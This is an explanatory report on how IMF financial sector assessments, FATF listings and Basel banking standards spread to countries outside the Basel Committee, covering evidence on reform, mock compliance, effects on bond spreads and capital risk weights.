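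By the end of 2020 the programme had covered 157 of the IMF's 190 members, according to the IMF's *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (2021). The other 33 held 0.3% of the world's financial assets.

### Who has to accept an assessment

Assessments were voluntary at first, and rich countries seldom asked for one. In 2010, after the financial crisis of 2007–09, which began in the United States and Europe, the IMF made assessments compulsory every five years for the 25 jurisdictions whose financial sectors mattered most to the rest of the world. It raised the number to 29 in 2013 and 47 in 2021, though some of the later additions must be assessed only every ten years.

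Financial sector assessments are compulsory for some countries, and all others can decline them. The IMF's *Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP)* lists 11 assessments for 2025. Seven were compulsory, including those of China, France and India. The other four countries, Azerbaijan, Moldova, Oman and Uzbekistan, had asked for theirs, and none has a seat on the Basel Committee. The formal duty therefore falls largely on countries that help to write the standards. It is only a duty to take part, and a government may reject the advice.

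### Grades and what the public sees

Oman's assessment was to include a full grading of its bank supervision against the Core Principles. For such a grading, the supervisor first assesses itself. The visiting team then studies the law and interviews officials and bankers to find out what supervisors do in practice. There are now 29 principles, each with a list of essential criteria, and the team gives a grade for each principle.

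| Grade | When assessors give it |
|---|---|
| Compliant | The country meets all the essential criteria without significant gaps |
| Largely compliant | The gaps are minor, and the supervisor seems able and willing to close them |
| Materially non-compliant | Rules exist, but the gaps are severe and supervision has clearly not been effective |
| Non-compliant | The country has not put the principle into practice in any substantial way |

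A country that copies a good law but ignores it should be graded materially non-compliant, so the scale offers some protection against mock compliance. Unlike poor FATF ratings, poor grades do not lead to further review.

The assessment team gives the government its full recommendations in a confidential document. The IMF's board then discusses a summary report, which the IMF expects the government to publish but cannot require it to. Governments have released just over 80% of these summaries since the 2010 financial year, according to *2021 Financial Sector Assessment Program Review* (Oura and Towe, 2021), a background paper on the programme's influence. They release the detailed reports that contain the grades much less often.

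The IMF also writes fewer of those detailed reports than it did before 2014. The standards grew longer and more complex after the financial crisis, and full grading became a burden for assessors and governments. The clubs that write the banking, insurance and securities standards agreed that assessors could examine selected areas without grading them. Published grades have probably become a weaker source of pressure, because outsiders may find only old grades for a country, or none.

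### What a regulator gains

Many regulators want the assessment for use at home. In a 2019 survey of national authorities, 89% named independent evaluation as a benefit of the programme for their own country, while only 28% named comparison with other countries. The programme had also encouraged discussion between financial regulators and the rest of the government, according to 62%. If a bank supervisor has asked parliament for years for the power to remove a bank's directors, a poor grade from the IMF lets the supervisor present the request as an international requirement instead of a bid for more power.

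Foreign experts can then help to draft the law. The IMF provides technical assistance only when a country asks for it, but gives weight to gaps that assessors have found. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, Jamaica, Mauritania and Moldova have all had such help. The IMF's *The Financial Sector Stability Fund (FSSF)* describes a separate scheme for poorer countries, begun in late 2017, in which a review of a country's weaknesses guides later assistance. This help spreads the standards because a ministry with few specialists tends to adopt the model its advisers know.

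An assessment can also influence regulators before it begins. The IMF is due to assess Curaçao and Sint Maarten, two Caribbean territories that share a central bank, in 2027. In preparation, the central bank plans to introduce Basel II and III in full and enforce its rules more strictly, according to the Curaçao Chronicle's *IMF assessment in 2027 to test resilience of financial sector* (2026).

### Pakistan's loan

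A government can ignore advice more easily than a loan condition. In July 2019 the IMF approved a loan of about $6 billion to Pakistan, which had been on the FATF's grey list for a year and had no FATF seat. According to programme documents on the website of Pakistan's Ministry of Finance, the country needed about $23 billion in external financing for the next fiscal year alone. Pakistan therefore also depended on other lenders, several of which wanted an IMF programme in place.

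One condition required Pakistan to strengthen its defences against money laundering and terrorist financing (AML/CFT) by the end of October 2019. The Business Recorder's *There will be no tax amnesty schemes, IMF told* quotes Pakistan's letter to the IMF, which described the condition as the "adoption of measures to strengthen the effectiveness of the AML/CFT framework". The government did not finish by then and asked to move the deadline to June 2020.

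The IMF still released the next $452.4 million to Pakistan in December, while calling for faster progress against money laundering, as Dawn's *Economic reforms on track* (2019) reported. It could because the unmet condition was a "structural benchmark", which the IMF's board weighs when it reviews a programme. If it had been a "performance criterion", Pakistan would have needed a formal waiver to get the money.

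The condition may still have had some effect. According to Dawn's *Another hurdle crossed as FATF meetings loom*, Pakistani officials said major progress came after the IMF identified compliance with the FATF plan as important for money from abroad. But Pakistan was also trying to avoid the black list at the time, and it left the grey list only in October 2022, three years after the original deadline.

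Some economists in Pakistan argued that the IMF should not have made the FATF's plan a condition of a loan. The Business Recorder replied that the IMF takes part in FATF meetings and had set out its own policy on money laundering earlier that year. This explains the IMF's interest but doesn't show that the condition belonged in the loan. A better defence is that a harsher FATF listing could have cut off the foreign money that the programme's calculations depended on.

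The IMF can apply more pressure before it agrees to lend. Lebanon, which is also on the grey list, was still seeking an agreement in November 2026, and the main obstacle was a law on restructuring its banks, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *IMF says more progresses needed on Lebanon's banking sector reform*.

### How the IMF came to assess the FATF standards

Until 2001 the IMF treated money laundering largely as a matter for police and prosecutors. Its board accepted the FATF Recommendations as the relevant standard that April, but many of its members did not want the IMF involved in law enforcement. After the attacks of 11 September, the governments that direct the IMF asked it to do more, including on terrorist financing.

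The IMF objected to the way the FATF listed non-members and agreed to help only if the FATF paused its listings. In 2002 the IMF and the World Bank began a one-year trial of assessments against the FATF standards, using a method agreed with the FATF. They made the assessments permanent in 2004.

The FATF gained assessors who could enter almost any country. Today FSAP teams often rely on mutual evaluations by the FATF and its regional bodies instead of repeating the work, so those findings also reach the IMF's board.

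### Whether assessed countries reform more

Almost 95% of the national authorities in the 2019 survey said they had partly or fully carried out the FSAP's recommendations. The heads of the IMF's country teams judged that only about three-quarters of the recommendations had been at least partly carried out. Governments without major financial centres reported slightly more progress than those with them, but later FSAP teams found the opposite when they checked. Governments without major centres may therefore overstate their progress, or assessors may judge them more strictly.

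Governments most often blamed politics for the recommendations they had not carried out. Those with major financial centres were more likely to say they disagreed with the IMF on technical grounds, while others cited a lack of capacity or said the assessment was too recent.

The IMF does not keep up the pressure for long. Oura and Towe found that 90% of its Article IV reports discussed the results of the FSAP's stress tests in the year of the assessment, but only 15% did so two years later. The IMF usually lets governments report their own progress, whereas the FATF enforces deadlines.

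None of these figures compares assessed countries with similar unassessed ones. Such a comparison would be difficult, because so few members have never had an assessment and those few have tiny financial sectors. Governments that volunteer may also be the ones already planning reforms. Oura and Towe acknowledge that the advice may only have endorsed what a government was going to do anyway.

Moldova had both a Financial Sector Assessment Program (FSAP) review and a banking crisis in 2014. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) reports that it had still taken no steps towards Basel II by 2015. The IMF's *Republic of Moldova* (2026) finds that bank oversight and the rules against money laundering have notably improved since then. But Moldova had also lost a large sum to bank fraud, borrowed from the IMF and applied to join the European Union, and any of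 these could have led to the same reforms without the FSAP.

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office judged that the FSAP had been influential in strengthening Nigeria's regulation and had given Chinese officials important material for their decisions. These findings rest partly on interviews with participants, so they are better evidence that officials used the reports than that the reports changed the outcome. The IMF planned to complete its next review of the programme in 2026, according to ONBC, which represents the Nordic and Baltic countries on the IMF's board.

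### Advice on Basel II and III

A country does not have to adopt Basel II or III to earn a good grade under the Core Principles. Assessors hold it to one of those frameworks only if it has chosen to apply it. In 2005, IMF and World Bank staff advised countries with weak supervision to fix that first rather than rush into Basel II. A poor country that enforces simpler capital rules can therefore earn a better grade than one that announces Basel III but cannot implement it. Curaçao and Sint Maarten's plan to introduce Basel II and III in full goes further than the Core Principles require.

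*Navigating global banking standards in developing countries* (te Velde, 2019) reports on a project covering 11 cases in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The project also found that the international institutions put less direct pressure on countries to adopt the standards than scholars had assumed. The institutions' advice did encourage adoption of Basel II and III in some places, most clearly in the West African Economic and Monetary Union, whose eight members share a central bank. The union had taken no steps towards Basel II by 2015 but was among the most ambitious adopters a few years later. Te Velde urges the IMF and the World Bank to promote rules that fit each country, which suggests that their advice has not always done so.

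### Whether the IMF's membership supplies consent

The IMF's board formally approves standards for use in assessments, so defenders of the system can argue that non-members, nearly all of which have a vote in the IMF, have agreed to them. In May 2021, for example, the board endorsed rules for winding up failed insurers "for the purposes of undertaking assessments", according to the IMF's *Executive Board Minutes 21/46-1* (2022). The Financial Stability Board, which has members from only 24 jurisdictions, had written the rules, and the IMF's board did not redraft them.

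A country's votes in the IMF depend mainly on the size of its economy. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the countries with seats on the Basel Committee together have roughly 70%. Those countries could approve a Basel standard for use in assessments without any votes from countries outside the committee. In practice the IMF's board usually decides by consensus, but its members know how a vote would go.

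Most countries also share a director. Moldova's is always Dutch or Belgian, and both the Netherlands and Belgium sit on the Basel Committee. At the time of the 2021 decision, more than 40 countries in sub-Saharan Africa shared two of the 24 directors. They gained a third in 2024.

The argument that non-members consent is stronger for the assessments themselves. Most non-members can refuse an assessment, although a government that needs a loan is less free to do so, and all can keep the report private. In 2002 the board won a pause in FATF listings, which was a real concession to non-members but gave them no vote on the Recommendations.

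## Why countries outside the Basel Committee adopt its rules

The Basel Committee has no grey list, and a country can earn good grades from IMF assessors without adopting Basel II or III. Many non-members have adopted parts of them anyway. In 2015 the Financial Stability Institute, an arm of the BIS that supports supervisors, surveyed regulators in 100 jurisdictions outside the Committee. According to Jones and Zeitz, 71 were applying at least one part of Basel II and another 19 had drafted rules. For Basel III, 41 were applying some part and 40 had started work.

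### What non-members adopt and what they leave out

Many of these countries had adopted very little. Jones and Zeitz divided Basel II into ten components and Basel III into eight, and found that non-members had adopted an average of 3.5 and 1.3 of them respectively, mostly the simpler ones. Only 19 jurisdictions let banks calculate risk with their own models, which supervisors need specialist skills to check. Of the 41 applying some part of Basel III, 34 had adopted its stricter definition of capital, but only 16 had adopted the countercyclical buffer, extra capital that regulators can demand when lending grows too fast. Even these figures may be too high, because the survey was voluntary and regulators with progress to report were probably more likely to answer.

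Hohl, Sison and colleagues (2018) reported in *The Basel framework in 100 jurisdictions* that, by May 2018, 60 of 100 non-members had the core of Basel III's capital rules in place, 10 used Basel II and 30 still used Basel I. Their survey covered a somewhat different set of countries and counted adoption differently, so the rise since 2015 is hard to measure. Many of the countries surveyed also had little choice, since 31 of the 60 on Basel III were in Europe, where EU law binds most of them to the standard. Outside Europe, 29 jurisdictions used Basel III and 29 used Basel I.

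Complexity does not explain every omission. Only 16 of the 100 had adopted the leverage ratio, a simple limit on banks' borrowing, while 54 had adopted the more complicated rule that banks be able to survive 30 days of stress. One reason is that the EU then required banks only to report their leverage.

The Committee's regular progress reports cover only its members. According to the Committee, three quarters of them had published rules for the final version of Basel III by the end of September 2026. At least one non-member, Malaysia, was ahead of some members. CreditSights' *APAC Banks* (2025) reports that Malaysia adopted the final rules in January 2025, when the United States had still not settled its timetable.

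### Five explanations and what each predicts

Regulators mostly cite safety as their reason. In a 2020 survey of 90 jurisdictions, some of them Committee members, those applying standards in full said they mainly wanted a more resilient banking sector, better compliance with the Core Principles, and rules in line with those of countries with similar banks. The World Bank and Basel Committee's *Proportionality in bank regulation and supervision* (2021) lists keeping correspondent banks, reassuring foreign supervisors and earning better credit ratings as lesser motives.

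However, few regulators would tell the World Bank that they had adopted a capital rule to improve their image. The Oxford-led project that te Velde described covered eleven developing-country cases and drew on more than 200 interviews with regulators, bankers and experts. It found that concern about financial risk was rarely the main reason for adopting the standards. *The Political Economy of Bank Regulation in Developing Countries* (Jones 2020), which presents the results, emphasises reputation and competition.

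Politicians may adopt the standards to attract foreign investors. In January 2016, three days after economic sanctions on Iran were lifted, its central bank governor promised to move quickly to the latest Basel rules. Iran wanted to bring back foreign lenders, who had little idea how sound its banks were. If this is the usual motive, we would expect a country to adopt the standards when its rivals for capital do. It need not adopt all of them, because partial adoption seems to send investors much the same signal, if they notice it.

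Local banks may want the standards so that they can expand abroad. Supervisors check how well a foreign bank is regulated at home before letting it in, as the Federal Reserve has done since 1991. South Korea and Taiwan, which were not members at the time, adopted Basel I largely because their regulators feared that foreign markets would close to their banks. If this explanation is right, a country's rules should come to resemble those of the places where its banks do business.

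Foreign banks could also encourage the countries they enter to adopt Basel rules. Moroccan authorities supervise a French bank's subsidiary in Morocco, while French authorities supervise its parent. If the two countries' rules match, the bank can use one set of calculations and the supervisors can compare their findings. Countries would therefore be expected to follow the home countries of their foreign banks, and the number of such banks would matter less than where they come from. In 2008, for example, Colombia and Madagascar each had six foreign banks. Colombia, whose foreign banks came from Germany, Spain, Britain and the United States, had adopted six components of Basel II. Madagascar, whose foreign banks came from France, Mauritius and Mali, had adopted one.

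Regulators also follow one another. They meet in regional groups, such as the Arab Committee on Banking Supervision, where they hear what their peers have adopted. A regulator whose banks fail can defend itself more easily if it followed an international standard than if it designed its own. Countries in the same group are therefore likely to adopt similar amounts of the Basel rules, even if few banks operate across their borders.

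The last explanation is that copying a finished text is easier than writing one. Adopting the rules may also cost local banks little, since many banks in developing countries already hold more capital than the Basel minimum. If this explanation is right, countries should widely adopt the simplest parts, whatever their foreign connections. It fits the 30-page Basel I well, but it fits Basel III, which runs to more than 600 pages, less well. It also cannot explain why a country that already has workable rules in Basel I would replace them.

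### The cross-country test

Jones and Zeitz (2019), in *Financial convergence in the financial periphery*, tested whether non-members adopted more of Basel II when countries they were linked to had adopted more of it. For each non-member and each type of link, they calculated the average number of Basel II's ten components that the linked countries had adopted a year earlier. In 2008, for instance, Nigerian banks had subsidiaries in Cameroon, Ghana, Rwanda, Uganda and Britain, so Nigeria's score for banks abroad was the average for those five countries.

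Jones and Zeitz then estimated how strongly each score predicted a country's own adoption, controlling for its region, the size of its financial sector, corruption, recent IMF agreements and other factors. The 2008 sample had 96 countries. The 2013 sample had 65, because several large emerging economies had joined the Committee in 2009 and they excluded EU members. The table shows how many extra components a country adopted for each extra component adopted by the countries it had links with.

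| Linked countries | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Those where its banks operate | 0.57 | Not significant |
| Home countries of its foreign banks | Not significant | Not significant |
| Fellow members of supervisors' groups | 1.09 | Not significant |
| Countries with the same credit rating, as rivals for capital | Not significant | About 0.28 |
| Trading partners | Not significant | Not significant |

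Trade did not predict adoption, which suggests that countries with open economies were not simply drifting towards the same rules. Jones and Zeitz attribute the change in results between the two years to a different sample of countries. Countries such as Brazil, China and South Korea, whose banks were expanding abroad, had joined the Committee by 2013. The smaller economies that remained outside had fewer such banks but still competed for investment.

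Taken literally, the surprisingly high figure for supervisors' groups means that regulators changed slightly more than the peers they were copying. Members of a group therefore probably share something else that the model leaves out, such as similar banking systems. Jones and Zeitz also tried four models designed to account for countries influencing each other at the same time. The effect of supervisors' groups held in all four, and the effect of rivals for capital held in three. The effect of banks abroad disappeared, but these models required either dropping all links to Committee members or treating the members as ordinary adopters, and either change could hide a real effect.

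The study also left out countries with fewer than 500,000 people, including many small offshore centres, where a reputation for sound regulation may matter most.

The evidence that foreign banks spread the standards is weak. In their earlier article, Jones and Zeitz found no significant link between adoption and the foreign-owned share of a country's banking assets. By contrast, countries with at least one of their own banks operating abroad had adopted 1.15 more components of Basel II by 2008 than otherwise similar countries. The Oxford researchers had expected foreign banks to lobby for the standards to gain an edge over local competitors, but found that these banks usually adapted to local rules.

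Domestic conditions mattered about as much as foreign links. In the 2008 sample, countries with larger financial sectors, less corruption and more concentrated banking adopted more of Basel II. Regulators therefore seem to give some weight to whether the rules suit their banks.

### Pakistan, Ghana and Ethiopia

The Oxford country studies show who pushed for adoption, which the statistics cannot. Pakistan had adopted 14 of the 18 components of Basel II and III by January 2019, the most of the eleven cases. The World Bank and the IMF drove the adoption of Basel I. Politicians who wanted a bigger financial sector then promoted Basel II, and regulators began promoting it too. By the time of Basel III, Pakistani banks had expanded abroad and were asking for the new rules themselves. Jones notes that Pakistan is unusual in that its politicians, regulators and large banks all came to support adoption.

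In Ghana, adoption depended on which party was in power. The New Patriotic Party wanted to make the country a financial centre for West Africa, while the National Democratic Congress preferred to direct credit to local industry and support Ghanaian banks. Ghana had taken no steps towards Basel II by 2015. The New Patriotic Party took office in 2017, and by January 2019 the country had eight components of Basel II and III in place. Ghana's links with foreign banks and regulators can hardly have changed that fast, so this is good evidence that politicians' plans matter. However, the central bank was also closing failed banks in those years, which gave it another reason for reform, which was to make banks safer.

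Ethiopia had adopted none of the 18 components of the Basel standards by January 2019, although neighbouring Kenya had adopted seven. Ethiopia's government wanted to steer credit itself, whereas the Basel standards are based on the assumption that markets allocate most lending. Ethiopia also had the least international banking sector of the eleven cases, so its banks would have gained little abroad from adopting the standards. Its regulators were short of money and staff, and the Basel Committee could not penalise the country. Ethiopia's incentives may be changing, since its parliament voted in December 2024 to let foreign banks in.

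### Mock compliance

Some governments want the reputation that comes with Basel rules but not the consequences of enforcing them. The political scientist Andrew Walter studied this in East Asia, where governments had promised to adopt international standards after the crisis of 1997–98. According to Jones and Zeitz's account of his work, powerful families in Malaysia and Thailand owned banks that lent heavily to the families' other businesses. These banks fought rules that would have made them disclose such loans. A government that needs both foreign capital and the support of such families has a reason to pass the rules and then enforce them weakly.

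Outsiders can easily miss it when a supervisor lets a bank overstate its capital. Suppose a bank has $1 billion in risk-weighted assets and $90 million in capital, a ratio of 9%, above the Basel minimum of 8%. Borrowers will never repay $40 million of its loans, but the supervisor lets the bank keep those loans on its books at full value. If the bank wrote them off, its capital would fall to $50 million and its ratio to about 5%. A foreign investor can read the regulation and the published ratio, and both look fine. To find the problem, someone would have to examine individual loans, which normally only the bank, its auditors and its supervisor can do.

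The Oxford project found mock compliance in three of its eleven cases. Angolan banks often lent to political insiders without collateral, and the government relied on those loans to keep its supporters loyal. After a balance-of-payments crisis in 2009 and a fall in oil prices from 2014, the country also needed to keep its banks connected to foreign markets, so it adopted five components of Basel II and III but did not enforce them. Nigeria's regulators sincerely wanted Basel II but did not enforce it strictly, because that would have forced them to intervene in several fragile banks, which could have led to job losses and damaged confidence in the rest. Vietnam formally adopted Basel II but largely stopped implementing it when its banks ran into trouble.

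Weak enforcement is sometimes unintentional. A supervisor with too few trained staff may try to apply a rule and fail. To observers abroad, this looks much the same as deliberate weak enforcement. Researchers have also documented similar behaviour among Committee members.

The cases of mock compliance in Angola, Nigeria and Vietnam support the view that concern for reputation drives much of the adoption. A rule that nobody enforces does almost nothing to make banks safer, but it can help a government impress investors until somebody checks.

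### Coercion, competition or choice

Governments seldom coerce each other over bank capital. Jones and Zeitz found little evidence that powerful states press others to adopt financial standards, except those of the FATF. The IMF does not consistently push for adoption either. Belize reported in 2015 that it was not adopting Basel II because the IMF had directly advised against it. Malaysia is very unlikely to have adopted the final Basel III rules under American pressure, since the United States had not yet applied them itself. The main exceptions are the European countries that must adopt the standards under EU law, and countries whose banks need a licence in a large foreign market.

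Competition for investment and international reputation explains more of the spread of Basel rules, especially the move from Basel I to the later standards. How much it influences a government depends on what that government wants. Ghana's two main parties faced the same international market when in power, but only one thought the rules worth adopting.

Regulators can also choose many of the details. Hohl and colleagues found that 97 of the 100 non-members had adjusted the capital rules, usually by simplifying them for smaller banks, although many made some requirements stricter than the Basel minimum. A country that can leave out half the components and still get most of the benefit is under much less pressure than one working through a FATF action plan.

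Far more countries adopt the Basel standards than are bound by them in practice. Taiwan had reason to think that ignoring Basel I would shut its banks out of foreign markets, but Ethiopia had much less to lose because its banks did almost all their business at home.

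## Whether investors and rating agencies reward compliance

Many governments outside the Basel Committee adopted its rules partly to impress foreign investors, and around 2000 international officials encouraged them to expect a reward. The Financial Stability Forum's *Issues Paper of the Task Force on Implementation of Standards* (2000) argued that countries would be more committed to its 12 key standards if lenders reflected compliance in credit ratings and interest rates. The Forum's *Final Report of the Follow-Up Group on Incentives to Foster Implementation* (2001) proposed telling business leaders in emerging economies that the standards would bring cheaper loans and more foreign investment, so that they would press their governments to comply. It cited a preliminary study by the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, which suggested that countries subscribing to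 the IMF's data standard might borrow at rates 2 to 3 percentage points lower than others.

The clubs did not guarantee cheaper credit in return for compliance, so it depended on lenders and rating agencies. In April 2001 Axel Nawrath, who chaired the Forum's group on incentives, suggested to the Basel Committee that supervisors check whether banks considered compliance in a foreign borrower's home country. But he did not ask the Committee to "hard wire" compliance into its capital rules.

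### What spreads and ratings measure

Researchers have used two measures to test whether investors and rating agencies reward compliance. The first is the spread, the extra interest a government pays on its dollar bonds compared with the US government. If the United States pays 4% and another country pays 9%, the spread is 5 percentage points, or 500 basis points. The second is the credit rating, a letter grade that reflects the opinion of an agency such as Moody's or Fitch on how likely a government is to repay. Spreads move every day, partly with investors' general mood, while ratings change much less often.

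A government with honest courts and careful budgets is more likely to repay its debts, so lenders would charge it less even if the standards did not exist. It also tends to have the trained staff to supervise banks and publish statistics on time, as the standards require. Keita, Leon and Lima (2019), in *Do Financial Markets Value Quality of Fiscal Governance?*, found that governments that manage their budgets better have higher ratings and lower spreads, and are more likely to have a rating at all. Simply comparing countries that meet the standards with those that don't would therefore overstate the standards' effect, because some of the difference comes from good government.

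Tiffin, Mulder and Christofides (2003), in *The Link Between Adherence to International Standards of Good Practice*, examined many standards together in emerging economies. They found that accounting standards, property rights and subscription to the IMF's data standard mattered most for spreads, while accounting standards, corruption and trade barriers mattered most for ratings. They did not single out bank supervision, and property rights and corruption describe how well a country is governed rather than whether it follows technical rules.

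### What lenders knew about the standards

Lenders could reward compliance only if they knew about it. In 2000 the Financial Stability Forum consulted more than 100 banks, fund managers, rating agencies and other firms in 11 jurisdictions, most of them major financial centres. According to the Forum's *Report of the Follow-Up Group on Incentives to Foster Implementation of Standards* (2000), most were unfamiliar with the 12 standards, and few explicitly considered compliance when they lent or invested.

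Some of this ignorance was temporary, because many of the standards were new, but it also had more lasting causes. Lenders worried more about unreliable courts and political upheaval than about the quality of regulation. Some pension funds and insurers followed a share index, which weights countries by the size of their stock markets. Rating agencies said they could already talk to national authorities directly and sometimes saw confidential data.

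Many lenders also found the assessments hard to use. The IMF and World Bank's Reports on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSCs) described a country's compliance in words, but many lenders wanted a score from 1 to 10 that they could put into a risk model. The Forum opposed simple scores and rankings because it thought judging risk was the lenders' job. Lenders liked the IMF's data standard partly because a country either met it or didn't. The FATF's lists are just as easy to use.

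In a second survey, the Forum found that awareness had grown among the firms it had consulted before. Of the 20 new firms it approached, 11 said they took compliance into account and eight, including the group's two rating agencies, said they did not. One of these agencies knew all 12 standards and the other knew none, though one agency said it used the standard on bank supervision to rate banks where it could.

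A later IMF survey was more encouraging. *Does Transparency Pay?* (Glennerster and Shin 2008) reports that about 60% of responding internationally active banks from the G7 countries said they used ROSCs in investment decisions. But a bank could give that answer if an analyst occasionally read one, whether or not it affected the interest rate.

### Publishing reports and data

Glennerster and Shin provide the best evidence that lenders reward countries for being open, and not only for being well run. They studied 23 emerging economies from 1999 to mid-2002, when the IMF gave governments three new ways to disclose information. A government could publish the IMF's regular report on the country's economy, publish a Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSC), or meet the IMF's Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS), which requires frequent, detailed figures on items such as central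 bank reserves.

The IMF's timetable helped Glennerster and Shin separate cause from effect. The IMF normally discussed each country's economy every 12 months, and had done so long before it let governments publish the reports. Colombia could first publish in December 1999 and Poland in March 2000, mainly because of when the IMF had last discussed them. Glennerster and Shin compared each country's spread before and after it became more open, and allowed for changes in other countries' spreads over the same period. For the average country, adopting all three reforms reduced the spread by 11%, or 55 basis points on a spread of 500.

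Governments with good news were still more likely to publish, which could have exaggerated the effect. Glennerster and Shin therefore made a second estimate, replacing each government's actual decision with a prediction based on the timetable and older facts about the country, such as its income. If good news had inflated the first estimate, the second should have been smaller. It was larger, at about 50%, but much less precise. They had no convincing explanation for the gap and relied on the lower figure.

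Countries that had been more secretive gained more, as did those with small debt markets, where investors have less reason to do their own research. Openness could lower spreads by reducing uncertainty, or by making it harder for a government to hide a growing deficit or shrinking reserves.

Moretti (2012), in *Transparency and Emerging Market Bond Spreads*, studied 18 emerging economies and found that publishing a Report on the Observance of Standards and Codes (ROSC) cut spreads by nearly 30 basis points between 1999 and 2007, while publishing the IMF's regular report had almost no effect. Glennerster and Shin had found the weakest evidence for ROSCs, so the two studies agree that publication lowers spreads but disagree about which document matters.

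The evidence on the data standard is more consistent. *Does transparency pay?* (Choi and Hashimoto, 2018) used daily data and found that investors reacted well to news that a country had subscribed to one of the IMF's data standards. Daily data make it possible to measure the reaction over a short period, which leaves less time for other events to affect bond prices. An IMF working paper, *Improving Sovereign Financing Conditions Through Data Transparency* (2022), also concluded that countries benefit financially from subscribing. The IMF published much of the research on the standards, and it has an interest in this result because it runs them.

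These results offer only limited support for the promise made in 2000. Glennerster and Shin recorded whether a government published a ROSC, not how well the country did in it, so a critical report counted the same as a flattering one. The data standard was also set by the IMF itself rather than by a club.

### The Core Principles and the safety of banks

Lenders would have good reason to reward compliance with the Basel Core Principles if it made banks safer, because governments often borrow heavily to rescue failed banks. In *Does Compliance with Basel Core Principles Bring Any Measurable Benefits?*, Podpiera (2006) tested whether it did in 65 countries between 1998 and 2002. Podpiera converted the grades given by IMF and World Bank assessors into points, from one for non-compliant to four for compliant, and added them up to score each country between 30 and 120. Each extra point was associated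 with a share of bad loans about 0.17 percentage points lower. A country that improved by one grade on ten items could expect its bad loans to fall from, say, 12% of all loans to 10.3%.

Podpiera had only one assessment per country, so the study could not follow a country's banks as its supervision improved. To isolate the effect of supervision, it used measures of corruption and government effectiveness, on the assumption that these affect bad loans only through supervision. This is doubtful, since banks in a corrupt country may lend to officials' friends whatever the supervisor does. In the main model, a statistical test of the assumption gave 5.97, just below the 6.0 needed to reject it. For developing countries alone, the estimated effect of supervision on bad loans was smaller and not statistically significant.

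A larger study, *Basel Core Principles and bank soundness* (Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache, 2011), covered more than 3,000 banks in 86 countries and found that neither a country's overall compliance nor any part of it was consistently related to the safety of its banks. It measured safety by each bank's Z-score, which shows roughly how far profits would have to fall, compared with their usual ups and downs, to wipe out the bank's capital. *Does Basel Compliance Matter for Bank Performance?* (2016), an IMF working paper on publicly listed banks, found no association between compliance and efficiency.

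The Core Principles may still be useful despite these results. Bad-loan figures and Z-scores both come from banks' own accounts, so hidden losses like those in the cases of mock compliance could conceal a real benefit of good supervision. But foreign investors see the same accounts, and would find little evidence in them that a country with good grades deserves a lower interest rate.

### What a lower spread is worth

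Glennerster and Shin calculated that a fall of 55 basis points would save a country with foreign debt equal to half its GDP 0.275% of GDP a year. For a country with a GDP of $20 billion and $10 billion of foreign debt, all of it in bonds, that is $55 million a year. The saving would grow to that level gradually, because existing bonds keep their old interest rates until they mature. If a tenth of the debt matures each year, the first year's saving is $5.5 million.

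Other estimates imply smaller savings. A World Bank paper, *Assessing the returns on investment in data openness and transparency*, estimated that sub-Saharan African countries could have cut their spreads by up to 14.5 basis points in 2018 if their data had been as open as those of the more transparent upper-middle-income countries. The table's compliance cost for the invented country, $10 million a year for extra supervisors, statisticians and computer systems, is an assumption, not a published estimate.

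| Fall in spread | Saving in the first year | Yearly saving once all debt has matured | When total savings exceed total costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 basis points (Glennerster and Shin) | $5.5 million | $55 million | Year 3 |
| 30 basis points (Moretti) | $3 million | $30 million | Year 6 |
| 14.5 basis points (World Bank paper) | $1.5 million | $14.5 million | Year 15 |

A finance minister who expects to serve four years would see a net gain only in the first case. A smaller country with $1 billion in debt would save at most $5.5 million a year, so it would lose money unless it could comply for much less than $10 million. Many poor countries also borrow mainly from the World Bank and other governments, at interest rates that do not follow bond spreads. The benefit could be larger than the table shows, however, if local companies' borrowing costs fell along with the government's.

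The comparison also overstates the reward for compliance, because the two larger estimates measure what a country gains by publishing information. Publishing a report the IMF has already written costs a government almost nothing, so a government could get much of the saving by publishing and spend far less on carrying out the report's advice.

### Ratings and the fear of a black mark

Rating agencies now give a lot of weight to how well a country is governed, but they mostly use broad measures. Fitch's model for rating governments, for example, relies heavily on the World Bank's governance indicators, which cover the rule of law, corruption and the general quality of regulation. A country could improve its bank supervision considerably without changing these indicators much.

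Rating agencies watch the FATF's lists. Moody's, for example, warned about Panama's return to the grey list. But a country can earn a better rating while it is listed. Fitch raised Turkey's rating from B to B+ in March 2024, mainly because the central bank had raised interest rates and the government had returned to more conventional economic policies. The FATF did not take Turkey off the grey list until three months later.

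Lenders also seem to treat secrecy as a warning sign. In the Forum's surveys, they said they would consider a country riskier if they learned it had refused to publish a ROSC. Respondents also proposed that officials publish a list of "non-cooperative" countries, as the FATF had already begun to do for money laundering.

Markets probably reward disclosure modestly and penalise countries for some forms of public censure, since FATF listing seems to reduce capital inflows for a time. There is little evidence that they reward detailed compliance with the Basel standards. A government that wants cheaper loans has good reason to publish its data and stay off the FATF's lists, but much less reason to make its banks recognise their losses.

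## How well Basel capital rules fit developing countries' banks

Investors seem to reward detailed compliance with the Basel standards only a little, so the main benefit a developing country can hope for from adopting them is safer banks. That benefit depends on whether the rules measure the risks the country's banks take.

### The capital ratio, loan by loan

A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, and the minimum is 8%. A $100 loan with a risk weight of 100% adds $100 to risk-weighted assets, so the bank needs $8 of capital for it. If the risk weight is 20%, the bank needs $1.60.

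Under the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach*, banks look up risk weights in tables. Loans to a firm with a top credit rating get a weight of 20%, and loans to a firm with no rating get 100%. The weight is 85% for an unrated small business, defined as one whose group has annual sales of no more than €50 million. It falls to 75% if the bank lends the business no more than €1 million in total and the loan is a tiny part of the bank's lending to households and small firms.

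With its supervisor's permission, a bank can use its own models instead. It then applies a Basel Committee formula to estimates of the chance that the borrower defaults, the share of the loan the bank would then lose, the amount owed and, in some cases, the time left to repay. Saudi Arabia's central bank (SAMA) published sample results in *Illustrative Risk Weights Calculated Under the Internal Ratings-Based (IRB) Approach* (2022). The table below uses its figures for loans of two and a half years on which the bank would lose 40% after a default. The yearly chances of default are assumptions.

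| Loan of $100 to | Standard weight | Capital | Weight from the formula | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated firm (0.05% chance of default) | 20% | $1.60 | 17% | $1.40 |
| Unrated firm (1%) | 100% | $8.00 | 82% | $6.60 |
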